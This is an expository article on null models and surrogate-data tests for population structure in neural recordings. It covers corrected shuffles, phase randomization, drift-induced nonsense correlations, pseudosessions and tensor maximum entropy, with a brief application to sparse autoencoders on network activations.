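# Null models for structure in neural populations and network activations

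## What population structure is and why it needs a null model

A null model is a procedure for generating artificial data that share a few simple properties with a real neural recording and are otherwise random. Neuroscientists use it as a control. Experiments now record from tens to thousands of neurons, and much of the analysis looks for population structure, which means patterns in the neurons' joint activity that no single neuron shows. Examples include a weighted sum of many neurons' activity that tracks an animal's decision and a loop that the activity of the whole group traces during a movement. Interest in these patterns has grown, and the 2019 review *Towards the neural population doctrine* describes a trend towards treating the population as the essential unit of computation in the brain.

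Some of this structure, though, comes from simpler features of the data. Firing rates change smoothly, and those of neurons in one brain area tend to rise and fall together, so sums and paths computed from them will often look orderly whatever the circuit is doing. In *Structure in neural population recordings* (2017), Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham asked whether published population structure might be an expected byproduct of simpler phenomena, and built tests that measure how much of it those phenomena would produce on their own.

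### Firing rates as a tensor

An experiment of this kind repeats each condition many times. A condition is one combination of stimulus, choice or movement, such as a reach to the upper left. Spikes are noisy from one repetition to the next, so the analyst smooths them in time and averages over repetitions, which leaves one firing-rate curve for each neuron in each condition. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, collected an average of 810 trials per neuron while monkeys made 27 to 108 kinds of reach, depending on the dataset.

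Averaging over trials lets researchers combine neurons recorded on different days into one dataset, because the neurons were all recorded under the same conditions. But it also removes the fluctuations that neurons share on individual trials. In such data, correlation between neurons means that their averaged responses resemble each other.

With $T$ times, $N$ neurons and $C$ conditions, the averages fill a three-way array, or third-order tensor, whose entry $x_{tnc}$ is the firing rate of neuron $n$ at time $t$ in condition $c$. The data from one monkey in the reaching study cover 118 neurons and 27 reaches. Sampled at 20 time points, they would fill a tensor with 63,720 entries.

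Most of the field's vocabulary describes ways of slicing this array. A neuron's tuning is how its firing rate varies across conditions at a fixed time. For example, a cell might fire 40 spikes per second before leftward reaches and 10 before rightward ones. MacLean and Hatsopoulos describe a tuning curve as the trial-averaged response of a single neuron. Within one condition, a neuron's rate changes smoothly over time, so the rate at 100 ms is a good guess at the rate at 110 ms. Part of that smoothness is biological and part comes from the analyst's filter. Two neurons are correlated when their rates vary together across conditions and time, as when both fire more for leftward reaches and peak just before the arm moves.

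A neuron has mixed selectivity when it is tuned to several task variables at once. Suppose a task has a choice $s$ (left is $-1$, right is $+1$) and a stimulus modality $m$ (sound is $-1$, light is $+1$), and neuron A fires at $20 + 5s + 5m$ spikes per second while neuron B fires at $20 + 5s - 5m$. Neither neuron's rate alone always identifies the choice. Such selectivity need not reflect careful wiring. According to *Randomness with constraints*, a review of random models in biology, networks with random connections and balanced excitation and inhibition reproduce the single-cell selectivity and correlation patterns of mouse cortex without any tuning of the model.

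A readout is a weighted sum of neurons' activity,

$$y_{tc} = \sum_{n} w_n\, x_{tnc},$$

or, in geometric terms, a projection of the population onto the direction $w$. In the example, A plus B equals $40 + 10s$, a pure choice signal, and A minus B equals $10m$, a pure modality signal. Both readouts are clean although both neurons are mixed.

Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses readouts by a fixed rule. It treats the population's activity at each time and condition as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The first component is the direction along which the points spread most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. The variance explained by a component is its share of the total spread. If two neurons' rates always rise and fall in proportion, one component explains all the variance of the pair. In the reaching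 data, the second and third components together explained 29% of the variance.

### The primary features

Elsayed and Cunningham's name for the simpler facts that a test takes as given is primary features. In a tensor they are means and covariances, one of each for times, for neurons and for conditions. The marginal means are

$$\mu^T_t = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{n,c} x_{tnc}, \qquad \mu^N_n = \frac{1}{TC}\sum_{t,c} x_{tnc}, \qquad \mu^C_c = \frac{1}{TN}\sum_{t,n} x_{tnc}.$$

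Subtracting them, and correcting for having subtracted the grand mean $\mu$ three times instead of once, gives the centred tensor

$$\bar{x}_{tnc} = x_{tnc} - \mu^T_t - \mu^N_n - \mu^C_c + 2\mu.$$

The three covariance matrices, up to a constant factor, are then

$$(\Sigma_T)_{tt'} = \sum_{n,c} \bar{x}_{tnc}\,\bar{x}_{t'nc}, \qquad (\Sigma_N)_{nn'} = \sum_{t,c} \bar{x}_{tnc}\,\bar{x}_{tn'c}, \qquad (\Sigma_C)_{cc'} = \sum_{t,n} \bar{x}_{tnc}\,\bar{x}_{tnc'}.$$

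Smoothness makes the entries of $\Sigma_T$ large near the diagonal, where $t$ and $t'$ are close. $\Sigma_N$ holds the correlations between neurons. $\Sigma_C$ reflects the tuning that neurons share. If most cells respond similarly to two neighbouring reach directions, the entry for that pair of conditions is large. For a centred readout $w$ of unit length, the variance explained is $w^\top \Sigma_N w$ divided by the trace of $\Sigma_N$, and the principal components of the centred data are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma_N$.

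For the 20-by-118-by-27 tensor above, the means and covariances come to fewer than 8,000 numbers, about an eighth as many as the tensor contains. A great many different datasets have the same means and covariances.

The list's coverage of all three directions of the array matters because datasets differ in which direction is most regular. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* compared recordings from primary visual and motor cortex and measured how few degrees of freedom were needed along each direction. Every visual dataset was simplest across neurons and every motor dataset was simplest across conditions, a difference that surface features of the responses did not reveal.

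### Four findings and what might lie behind them

Elsayed and Cunningham opened with four examples of population structure from different brain areas. In each example, a simpler fact might be enough to produce the structure.

The parietal example applies the toy calculation above to real neurons. Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, recorded from the posterior parietal cortex of rats making decisions about sights and sounds. They found task variables distributed randomly across the neurons, with no sign of a separate cell type for each variable. Yet population readouts can separate the animal's choice from the modality of the stimulus. The tuning itself may explain this, because if many neurons each carry a random mixture of choice and modality, some weighted sum will cancel one and keep the other.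 At any single moment, if there are at least as many neurons as conditions and no condition's population pattern is a weighted sum of the others, every assignment of values to conditions has a readout that reproduces it, even an assignment made by coin toss.

In the prefrontal cortex example, the activity of individual neurons rises and falls while an animal holds a stimulus in memory, but a suitable readout of the population stays steady throughout the delay. Correlation over time and the large number of neurons might explain this steadiness. A neuron whose tuning drifts slowly still has similar tuning half a second later, and in a sum over many such neurons the separate drifts partly cancel.

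In the locust, about 830 projection neurons carry smell signals out of the antennal lobe, the insect's first olfactory relay, and some 90% of them change their firing when an odour is present. In *Population Coding and Reconstruction of Complex Stimuli in the Locust Olfactory System*, Broome (2006) presented two odours with varying delays between them. The joint activity tracked the changes quickly, and when the odours overlapped it often matched neither odour alone nor their mixture. Plotted over time, such responses form trajectories, which in a further experiment with rapidly varying odours depended on what the animal had smelled before. But smooth firing rates alone make any such trajectory continuous, and if most neurons respond similarly to similar stimuli, the trajectories for those stimuli will run close together. Orderly trajectories are therefore weak evidence of special population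 dynamics, though smooth rates and similar responses do not so easily explain the unusual activity during overlap.

The last and most famous example is the reaching study, in which the activity of motor cortex rotated in the same direction for every kind of reach, although reaching is not a rhythmic movement. Churchland and colleagues found the plane of this rotation with a method called jPCA, and it captured on average 28% of the variance. Plotting one smooth bump of activity against another that lags it by a quarter of a cycle produces an arc. A population of smoothly firing neurons with a spread of peak times contains many such pairs, so smoothness and correlations between neurons might account for much of the rotation. Churchland and colleagues were aware of this possibility. They ran several shuffle controls, and they simulated neurons tuned to hand velocity, which gave no consistent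 rotations.

### The steps of a test

Intuition is a poor guide to how much of a finding a simpler feature of the data explains. A surrogate test estimates this in four steps.

1. Choose a summary statistic, a single number that measures the claimed structure. For rotations it might be how well a rotating linear system fits the data.
2. Decide which primary features to take as given. This choice is the null hypothesis: the data have these features and are otherwise random.
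3. Generate many surrogate datasets that keep the chosen features. Elsayed and Cunningham offered two ways of doing so, a corrected shuffle and sampling from a maximum entropy distribution.
4. Compute the statistic on every surrogate, repeating the whole analysis each time, and see where the real value falls in the resulting null distribution.

If $q_0$ is the value for the real data and $q_1, \dots, q_K$ are the values for $K$ surrogates, the usual p-value is

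$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : q_k \ge q_0\}}{K + 1},$$

so that 99 surrogates allow a p-value no smaller than 0.01.

A fair comparison repeats the whole analysis on the surrogates. jPCA searches for the plane with the strongest rotation, and such a search will find some rotation even in random data, so the same search must be run on the surrogates. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* followed this procedure closely. It used a network of interacting units to model OFF responses, which are bursts of activity after a sound stops. The study fitted the model to the real responses, then refitted it to surrogates with the same means and covariances across times, neurons and stimuli. The goodness of fit ($R^2$) was significantly higher for the real data, which the study took as evidence of collective dynamics beyond those correlations.

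The statistic must also be able to vary when the features preserved by the surrogates are fixed. Variance explained by the leading principal components is a bad choice for surrogates that preserve $\Sigma_N$, because $\Sigma_N$ almost completely determines it. Real and surrogate data would agree on it even if they differed in other structure.

### "Is it there?" and "Is there more than expected?"

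Held-out trials and error bars, rather than surrogate tests, address doubts about whether the structure exists. The readout for choice in parietal cortex exists if it predicts choices on trials not used to fit it, and a downstream brain area could use it whatever its origin. Likewise, the rotating plane contains 28% of the variance in the recordings, whatever the result of a surrogate test.

Surrogates help us judge how surprising a result is. If they show the same rotation as the data, motor cortex still rotates, but the rotation is no evidence for a mechanism beyond whatever produces the primary features of the responses, which are their smoothness, correlations and tuning. If the real statistic lies far outside the null distribution, these features are not enough to explain it, and some other property of the data must be involved. Whether an effect is real is therefore a separate question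 from whether it is surprising, since the primary features can fully account for a real effect, and even a modest effect can be larger than they would produce.

The second question matters most when the analyst has many choices to make. Humphries distinguishes a weak principle, that reducing a recording to a few dimensions is a convenient tool, from a strong principle, that the reduction reveals how circuits compute. Humphries also shows that seemingly innocuous choices about how to do the reduction can make either principle appear true.

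### Fisher's shuffles and the hunt for chaos

The logic goes back to Ronald Fisher's randomization tests of the 1930s. If a treatment has no effect, the labels "treated" and "untreated" are arbitrary, and swapping them should make no systematic difference. Fisher applied the idea to Charles Darwin's measurements of 15 pairs of maize plants, each with one cross-fertilised and one self-fertilised plant. The labels can be swapped within pairs in 32,768 ways, and the resulting differences in height form the null distribution.

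Surrogate data that preserve something more than the raw values came out of physics. Around 1990 many researchers were looking for chaos in erratic records such as brain waves and sunspot counts, typically by estimating the dimension of the underlying dynamics and treating a small value as a sign of chaos. Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992), in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, warned that simple autocorrelation, the resemblance of each value to the ones before it, could fool these estimators into signalling chaos where there was none. Their remedy was to generate random series with the same linear correlations as the data, run the estimator on those as well, and express the gap in standard deviations,

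$$S = \frac{|Q_D - \mu_H|}{\sigma_H},$$

where $Q_D$ is the statistic for the data and $\mu_H$ and $\sigma_H$ are its mean and standard deviation over the surrogates. They printed a chaotic series among seven surrogates of itself, and it is often hard to pick out the real one by eye.

Theiler and colleagues also envisaged a hierarchy of null hypotheses. Shuffling the time order of a series keeps its values and destroys everything else, so a difference between the series and its shuffles shows only that the series has some dependence over time. Surrogates with the same power spectrum, and hence the same autocorrelation, provide a harder test. Elsayed and Cunningham's surrogates form a similar hierarchy. Surrogate-T datasets keep the primary features across times only, surrogate-TN datasets keep those across times and neurons, and surrogate-TNC datasets keep those across times, neurons and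 conditions.

### Artificial networks

The same question arises for artificial neural networks, whose hidden units stand to inputs as neurons stand to conditions. Each input, such as a word in its context, produces a vector $a$ of $d$ activations, and the vectors for many inputs form a table in which researchers look for directions with a recognisable meaning. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In its standard form it computes

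$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,a + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i,$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, $m$ is usually much larger than $d$, and training minimises $\lVert a - \hat{a}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$ with the length of each $d_i$ held fixed. The squared term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the penalty with weight $\lambda$ keeps most of the $f_i$ at zero. Each index $i$ is a latent: it has a direction $d_i$ and a set of inputs on which it is active, meaning that $f_i > 0$. Researchers inspect those inputs and often find a common theme, such as legal language or the names of cities. But activations have means and covariances just as firing rates do, and an SAE trained on random vectors with the same mean and covariance would return a dictionary of latents as well.

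## Shuffling neural data and correcting the shuffle

The simplest way to make a surrogate dataset is to rearrange the real one. A shuffle needs no model of the neurons, and every value it produces is a measured firing rate. But rearranging a tensor along one direction usually disturbs structure along the others too, so the null hypothesis excludes more structure than the analyst intended, and rejecting it is less informative than it seems. *Comparing Surrogates to Evaluate Precisely Timed Higher-Order Spike Correlations*, which deals with raw spike trains, states that no surrogate can keep every feature of the spikes except the correlation under test.

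### What each shuffle keeps

To permute conditions, the analyst takes each neuron's $C$ response curves and reassigns them to conditions at random, with a fresh assignment for every neuron. Each curve stays whole, so the responses are as smooth as before. Applied to the centred tensor, this permutation leaves $\Sigma_T$ exactly as it was, because each entry of $\Sigma_T$ is a sum over all neurons and conditions and the order of a sum does not matter. The alignment between neurons disappears, however. Two cells that both preferred leftward reaches may now prefer different ones, so most of the correlation in $\Sigma_N$ vanishes, along with the pattern that shared tuning gave to $\Sigma_C$. The only correlations to survive come from time courses common to all conditions, as when two cells both ramp up before every reach. (Moving all the neurons' curves together would merely rename the conditions.)

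Permuting time points has nearly the opposite effect. If every neuron and condition gets the same new order of times, $\Sigma_N$ and $\Sigma_C$ do not change, since both sum over time. $\Sigma_T$ keeps the same entries but in scrambled positions, so the smoothness over time is lost.

*Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* explains why neither shuffle was enough to study how the coding of value and choice changes over a trial. Correlations between neurons limit the directions in which population activity can vary, and smoothness limits how quickly it can change. Either limit could make a representation look stable for trivial reasons. Shuffling times preserves only the correlations and shuffling conditions preserves only the smoothness, so the study needed surrogate data that preserved both.

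A circular shift moves a neuron's activity in time by a random amount and wraps the part that runs past the end back to the beginning. *Temporal progression along discrete coding states during decision-making*, a study of taste cortex in mice, shifted each neuron independently on each trial, which preserved each cell's autocorrelation and altered the correlations between cells. In a second control, the study cut each trial into 5 ms bins and permuted the bins identically across neurons. This kept simultaneous firing intact and removed the autocorrelation. In averaged data, a circular shift also moves response peaks to arbitrary times and creates an artificial jump where the end of the curve meets the beginning.

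Phase randomization works on frequencies. A Fourier transform rewrites a series $x(t)$ as a sum of waves, $X(f) = A(f)e^{i\phi(f)}$, where $A(f)$ is the amplitude of the wave at frequency $f$ and $\phi(f)$ is its phase, which fixes where the peaks fall. As Prichard and Theiler (1994), in *Generating surrogate data for time series with several simultaneously measured variables*, set out, the analyst adds a random angle $\psi(f)$ to each phase and transforms back:

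$$\tilde{x}(t) = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\{X(f)\,e^{i\psi(f)}\}, \qquad \psi(-f) = -\psi(f).$$

The condition on the right ensures that the result is real-valued. Keeping the amplitudes unchanged preserves the circular autocorrelation, which treats the last sample as a neighbour of the first.

With several neurons, using independent random angles for each one destroys the correlations between them. Prichard and Theiler avoided this by adding the same random angles to the phases of every series. The correlation between two series depends on the difference between their phases, and adding the same angle to both doesn't change that difference. *Surrogate time series* applies the idea to simultaneous records of heart rate and breathing, and its surrogates keep the relation between the two. Prichard and Theiler tested their method on a 16-channel recording of brain waves from a resting volunteer. An estimate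 of the signal's dimension was significantly lower than in 39 surrogates, at least when they used few channels. For some surrogates the gap was only a few percent, and they called the difference significant but not substantial.

Adding the same random phases to every neuron's series can preserve too much structure, because it keeps the correlation between every pair of neurons at every time lag, which is more than the primary features. It is equivalent to passing all the series through one linear filter, so if the rates obey a linear dynamical system, the filtered rates obey the same system, apart from effects at the ends. Comparing data with these surrogates therefore cannot show whether linear dynamics, including rotations, exceed what the primary features would produce. Phase-randomized surrogates also look odd, at least when the phases are independent across neurons, and *The Largest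 Response Component in the Motor Cortex Reflects Movement Timing* describes such responses as essentially filtered noise.

The table summarises what happens to a tensor of averaged responses. "Trace" means one neuron's curve in one condition.

| Shuffle | Features across times | Features across neurons | Features across conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permute conditions, separately for each neuron | Kept | Means kept; correlations lost, except from time courses common to all conditions | Lost |
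| Permute times, in the same order for all traces | Smoothness lost | Kept | Kept |
| Circular shift, separately for each trace | Smoothness kept except at the join; mean time course lost | Means kept; correlations lost, except between time-averaged rates | Tuning of time-averaged rates kept; the rest lost |
| Random phases, separately for each trace | Smoothness kept; mean time course lost | As for circular shifts | As for circular shifts |
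| Random phases, the same for all traces | Smoothness kept; mean time course lost | Kept | Kept |

None of these keeps the primary features in all three directions. Spike dithering, which moves each spike by a small random amount, has a different purpose. According to *Comparing Surrogates*, shifts of less than 25 ms destroy millisecond-scale coordination between neurons but preserve slower dependencies. Smoothing and averaging have already blurred this fine timing, so dithering would hardly change a tensor of averaged rates.

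### Two worked examples

An example with two neurons and four stimuli shows how a shuffle that removes correlations between neurons can mislead. Suppose neuron A fires at 10, 20, 30 and 40 spikes per second for the four stimuli and neuron B fires at 12, 22, 32 and 42. The two rise and fall together, so their sum explains all of the pair's variance. If we permute B's responses to 32, 12, 42 and 22, the correlation falls to zero and the sum explains only half the variance, as would any other readout of the pair. More generally, if two neurons have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, their sum explains a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of their total variance.

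If two tuned neurons have a correlation of 0.98, their sum explains 99% of the variance. Shuffling that reduces the correlation to 0.22 lowers this to 61%. With enough stimuli, a shuffle test will then show significant population structure, but only because the two neurons resemble each other, which is already visible when each is plotted separately. If the surrogates restore the original correlation, the sum of the two neurons again explains 99% of the variance and the result is no longer significant.

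A shuffle can also exaggerate an effect that is real. In a coupled oscillator, each neuron's activity drives changes in the other's. The simplest such pair obeys

$$\dot{x}_1 = -\omega x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = \omega x_1,$$

where the dot means rate of change and $\omega$ sets the speed of the cycle. Suppose the analyst samples the pair 12 times per cycle, in many conditions that start at evenly spread points of the cycle, and measures how well a linear system predicts each sample from the one before. For the oscillator $R^2$ is 1. Permuting the time points of a long recording brings it close to 0.

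The coupling is real, and the time shuffle correctly detects an effect, but it greatly overstates the effect's size because it destroys the smoothness of the responses along with the coupling. Randomly reassigning the second neuron's curves to conditions removes the coupling while preserving the smoothness. Each neuron's current sample still predicts its next one, with a correlation of $\cos 30^\circ$, or 0.87, so $R^2$ is about 0.75. Only the remaining 0.25 depends on the relation between the two neurons.

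Permuting conditions thus produces a false positive for the tuned pair, and permuting times inflates the effect for the oscillator. Both errors favour the claim being tested, because shuffled data are less orderly than real data in nearly every respect. Almost any measure of order will therefore be higher in the recording than in the shuffled data.

### Corrected Fisher randomization

Elsayed and Cunningham's corrected Fisher randomization (CFR) shuffles the data, then mixes the shuffled neurons to restore the features that the shuffle destroyed.

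1. Subtract the marginal means from the data, which gives the centred tensor $\bar{x}$.
2. Permute the conditions independently for each neuron. Call the result $\tilde{x}$.
3. Apply an $N$-by-$N$ weight matrix $K$, so that surrogate neuron $m$ is $y_{tmc} = \sum_n K_{mn}\,\tilde{x}_{tnc}$.
4. Choose $K$ to make the covariances of $y$ as close as possible to those of the data, while holding the marginal means of $y$ at zero.
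5. Add the original means back.

Step 3 makes each surrogate neuron a readout of the shuffled population. Step 4 minimises the sum of three normalised errors,

$$\frac{\lVert \Sigma_T - \hat{\Sigma}_T(K)\rVert^2}{\lVert \Sigma_T\rVert^2} + \frac{\lVert \Sigma_N - \hat{\Sigma}_N(K)\rVert^2}{\lVert \Sigma_N\rVert^2} + \frac{\lVert \Sigma_C - \hat{\Sigma}_C(K)\rVert^2}{\lVert \Sigma_C\rVert^2},$$

where the hats mark the covariances of the surrogate and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The division puts the errors on one scale. All three covariance matrices have the same trace, the total variance of the data, but a matrix whose variance lies in a few directions has larger entries and would otherwise dominate the sum.

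The optimization also has to hold the condition means and time means at zero, because the shuffle disturbs the condition means and the reweighting can disturb the time means. The neuron means stay at zero without a constraint, because a weighted sum of curves that each average to zero also averages to zero.

In the two-neuron example, a reweighting can restore the correlation without restoring the original data. If we leave out time, centre each neuron on its own mean and match only the covariance between neurons, a matrix $K$ with all four entries equal to $1/\sqrt{2}$ restores the correlation exactly.

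| Firing rate | Stimulus 1 | Stimulus 2 | Stimulus 3 | Stimulus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, recorded | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| B, recorded | 12 | 22 | 32 | 42 |
| A, shuffled | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| B, shuffled | 32 | 12 | 42 | 22 |
| A, corrected | 17.9 | 10.9 | 39.1 | 32.1 |
| B, corrected | 19.9 | 12.9 | 41.1 | 34.1 |

The corrected neurons have the original means and variances and again rise and fall together, but both now respond most to stimulus 3. A readout of their sum explains all the variance, as it does in the recorded pair, so a test based on these surrogates would not show anything unusual in the recording.

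For larger populations, if the only target is $\Sigma_N$, any matrix of the form $K = \Sigma_N^{1/2}\,U\,\tilde{\Sigma}_N^{-1/2}$ still restores it exactly, where $\tilde{\Sigma}_N$ is the covariance after the shuffle (assumed invertible) and $U$ is any rotation. The other two covariances have no such formula, so CFR needs a numerical search. In the reaching example, with 20 times, 118 neurons and 27 conditions, $K$ has 13,924 adjustable entries and the three covariance matrices contain 7,609 distinct numbers to match, so a close fit is plausible. With few neurons and many times and conditions, $K$ has far fewer entries than there are numbers to match, so researchers should check the remaining error before relying on the test.

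Dropping terms from the sum gives the hierarchy of surrogates. Surrogate-T includes only the error in $\Sigma_T$, a matrix the shuffle does not change. These datasets are as smooth as the recording, but their neurons have no particular relation to one another. Surrogate-TN adds the error in $\Sigma_N$, so its datasets also preserve the correlations between neurons and the dimensions the population occupies. Surrogate-TNC includes all three terms, so its datasets also preserve the relations between conditions that come from tuning.

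Comparing the data with each type in turn helps locate the source of a finding. The structure in the tuned pair should exceed surrogate-T but not surrogate-TN, because it consists only of correlation between the two neurons. If structure exceeds surrogate-TN but not surrogate-TNC, the similarity of responses across conditions accounts for it. A result that exceeds only surrogate-T is weak evidence for anything about the population, since hardly anyone doubts that neurons in one area are correlated.

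CFR has two drawbacks. First, every surrogate neuron is a weighted sum of recorded curves, so the surrogates can keep structure that the analyst did not intend to preserve. For example, if all the recorded curves oscillate at 2 Hz, so does every weighted sum of them, regardless of the covariances. The surrogates may then show some of the effect under test, so that the test rejects the null hypothesis too rarely. Second, CFR requires a lot of computation, because each surrogate needs a new shuffle and its own optimization, and a null distribution requires hundreds of surrogates. The alternative is the tensor maximum entropy method, which draws datasets from a probability distribution instead of rearranging the recording.

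### Slow drift over a session

CFR starts from trial averages, which can hide drift during the recording. Over a session, the probe moves relative to the brain, some neurons fade out, and the animal tires. If the experimenter interleaves the conditions at random, each condition's average samples the whole session and the drift mostly cancels. But when the conditions come in long blocks, slow drift creates differences between their averages that look exactly like tuning. CFR doesn't correct this error because it treats all tuning in the data as real.

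The statistician Udny Yule named this problem in 1926, when he described a "nonsense correlation" between mortality and the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England. Any two quantities that drift slowly are likely to correlate over a limited period. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* recalls a satirical demonstration in which 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices. It also describes a more ordinary case, in which the probe loses a neuron after 100 trials, and those trials happened to form a block where most stimuli appeared on the left. Standard statistics will then show a strong link between the neuron and the block.

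Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, measured how badly common methods fail by simulating neurons whose activity had nothing to do with behaviour. Each simulation had 10 neurons and 200 trials. Each neuron's rate made on average two gradual steps up or down at random times, with slow noise added. Harris used the neurons to predict a task variable that switched between two values in blocks of 50 to 70 trials, and a continuous variable that drifted in the same way as the neurons but independently of them. For both variables, the usual significance test for linear regression was significant in all 1,000 simulations. The test assumes independent trials, but slow drift makes neighbouring trials nearly identical.

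Prediction on held-out trials, the usual evidence that a readout exists, fails here for the same reason. When the held-out trials were scattered through the session, the neurons appeared to predict the unrelated variable in 100% of simulations. Holding out unbroken stretches of trials reduced this to 54% for the block variable and 92% for the continuous one. Predicting later trials from earlier ones reduced it to 1% for the block variable but only to 61% for the continuous one.

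Circular shifts and phase randomization, both in the table above, also fail when the data drift. A circular shift puts a jump into a drifting series where its original end meets its beginning. Phase randomization avoids the jump by forcing the end of the series to match the beginning, but it spreads the energy of the original mismatch through the whole series as fast fluctuations. Both kinds of shuffled neurons therefore predict a smoothly drifting variable worse than the real neurons do, even when the real neurons are irrelevant to it, and the test gives a false positive.

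Harris found that a linear shift works much better. The analyst takes the middle stretch of the behavioural series and compares it with stretches of neural activity that start earlier or later, without wrapping either series around. The shifts run up to 19 trials in each direction, and the strict version of the test requires the true alignment to show a stronger association than all 38 shifted ones. In simulations, this version gave false positives in 2.7% of cases for blocks and 2.9% for the continuous variable, and it detected genuine correlations in 100% and 89% respectively. The test is guaranteed to limit false positives only if one of the series is stationary, meaning that its statistics over repeated sessions do not depend on the time since the session began.

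The most reliable remedy follows from Harris's definition of correlation as a relationship that holds consistently over repeats of the experiment, rather than over the time points of one session. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the entire history of neural activity in a session and $\mathbf{y}$ the entire history of the task variable. The two are unrelated if $P(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = P(\mathbf{x})P(\mathbf{y})$, however much each one drifts. When a computer generated $\mathbf{y}$ by known random rules, the experimenter can run those rules again to obtain pseudosessions, which are task sequences $\mathbf{y}'_1, \mathbf{y}'_2, \dots$ that the animal never saw. The analyst refits the prediction of each pseudosession from the real neural activity, then ranks the score for the true sequence among the scores for the simulated ones.

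Pseudosessions leave the neural data untouched, including its smoothness, correlations and drift, so the analyst doesn't have to choose which features to preserve. However, they test a weaker null hypothesis. Rejecting it shows only that the neurons have some relation to the task, not that the population has structure beyond the tuning of its cells.

Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, used the method to find where the mouse brain represents expectations. A stimulus appeared on the left or right, and the probability of its appearing on the right alternated between 0.2 and 0.8 in blocks of 20 to 100 trials. Findling and colleagues computed the best possible running estimate of that probability from the sequence of stimuli, then decoded the estimate from neural activity between trials. For 160 neurons in one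 part of the orbitofrontal cortex, the raw $R^2$ was 0.35. The median for pseudosessions, whose sequences were unrelated to the activity, was 0.07, a fifth of the raw value. Subtracting it gave a corrected value of 0.28 ($P = 0.001$). By the same test, 73 of 242 brain regions encoded the estimate significantly, before correction for the number of regions.

Simulation is harder in the many tasks where the next stimulus depends on what the animal has just done, because the experimenter cannot simply draw a new sequence. Harris and Miller (2023), in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*, show how conditional randomization can still give exact tests in such designs. Choices and movements are also hard to simulate, because no experimenter knows the rules that generate them.

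Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, dealt with each kind of variable separately in recordings from 139 mice performing the same task. For the side of the stimulus they used pseudosessions, typically 200 of them. For choices and rewards they fitted a model of the mouse's decisions to each session and let it respond to simulated stimuli. The model's expectation of a stimulus on the right follows a running average of past actions,

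$$\pi_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_t + \alpha\,\mathbb{I}(a_t > 0),$$

where $\mathbb{I}(a_t > 0)$ is 1 if the mouse chose right on trial $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. The resulting null distribution is only as good as the model. For the speed of the wheel that the mice turned, they had no reasonable model and borrowed real data, pairing the neurons with "imposter" sessions from other mice. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* used a similar control, with 200 artificial sessions cut from the joined-up records of all behavioural sessions.

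To make an imposter session, Meshulam and colleagues joined the trials of all other sessions end to end and cut out a stretch of the right length at a random point. The stretch can begin in the middle of one session and end in the middle of the next. Their mice responded more slowly towards the end of a session, and most imposters put a trend like this, shared by all animals, in the wrong place. If the neural recordings also have a typical trend over a session, the real behaviour could match them better than the imposters do for that reason alone.

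Exchanging whole sessions keeps the records aligned at their starts. Harris recommends this session permutation test for variables outside the experimenter's control. The test adds up how well neural activity predicts behaviour within each session and compares the total with totals for mismatched pairs of sessions. It requires at least five sessions under the same conditions, but they need not contain the same neurons. The neural and behavioural records from five sessions can be paired in 120 ways. A significant result may still reflect other differences between sessions. If successive recordings from one animal lose quality while its performance also declines, neural activity and behaviour will match best within sessions even though neither affects the other.

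## The tensor maximum entropy method

Tensor maximum entropy (TME), Elsayed and Cunningham's alternative to the corrected shuffle, preserves the recording's means and covariances but no other structure. It finds the most random probability distribution whose datasets have those means and covariances on average, then draws new datasets from it. The idea applies beyond tensors. Savin and Tkačik point out in *Maximum entropy models as a tool for building precise neural controls* that maximum entropy offers a general recipe for constructing surrogate data.

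Let $X$ be a random tensor of $T$ times, $N$ neurons and $C$ conditions, and let $\hat\Sigma_T(X)$, $\hat\Sigma_N(X)$ and $\hat\Sigma_C(X)$ be its covariances, computed as for the real data. The analyst first subtracts the marginal means from the recording. TME then looks for the density $p(X)$ that solves

$$\text{maximise } H(p) = -\int p(X)\log p(X)\,dX \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\hat\Sigma_T(X)] = \Sigma_T,\;\; \mathbb{E}[\hat\Sigma_N(X)] = \Sigma_N,\;\; \mathbb{E}[\hat\Sigma_C(X)] = \Sigma_C,$$

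with expected marginal means of zero. $H$ is the entropy and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over draws from $p$. Any single draw can miss the targets.

### Why the greatest entropy adds no structure

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. For a uniform distribution over some region, it is the logarithm of the region's volume. Structure confines the data to part of the available space, which lowers the entropy.

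Take two neurons and fix the variance of each at 1, with no constraint on their correlation $\rho$. If their joint distribution is Gaussian, its entropy is

$$H = \log(2\pi e) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2),$$

which is greatest at $\rho = 0$. A correlation of 0.98 would cost 1.6 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Maximising the entropy therefore removes any correlation that the constraints do not require. If the analyst adds the correlation to the constraints, it stays.

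The same holds for structure of every kind. Let $p^*$ be the maximum entropy distribution and $q$ any other distribution that meets the same constraints. Then

$$H(q) = H(p^*) - \int q(X)\log\frac{q(X)}{p^*(X)}\,dX.$$

The integral is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily one can tell samples of $q$ from samples of $p^*$. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. So the entropy of $q$ is lower than that of $p^*$ by this divergence.

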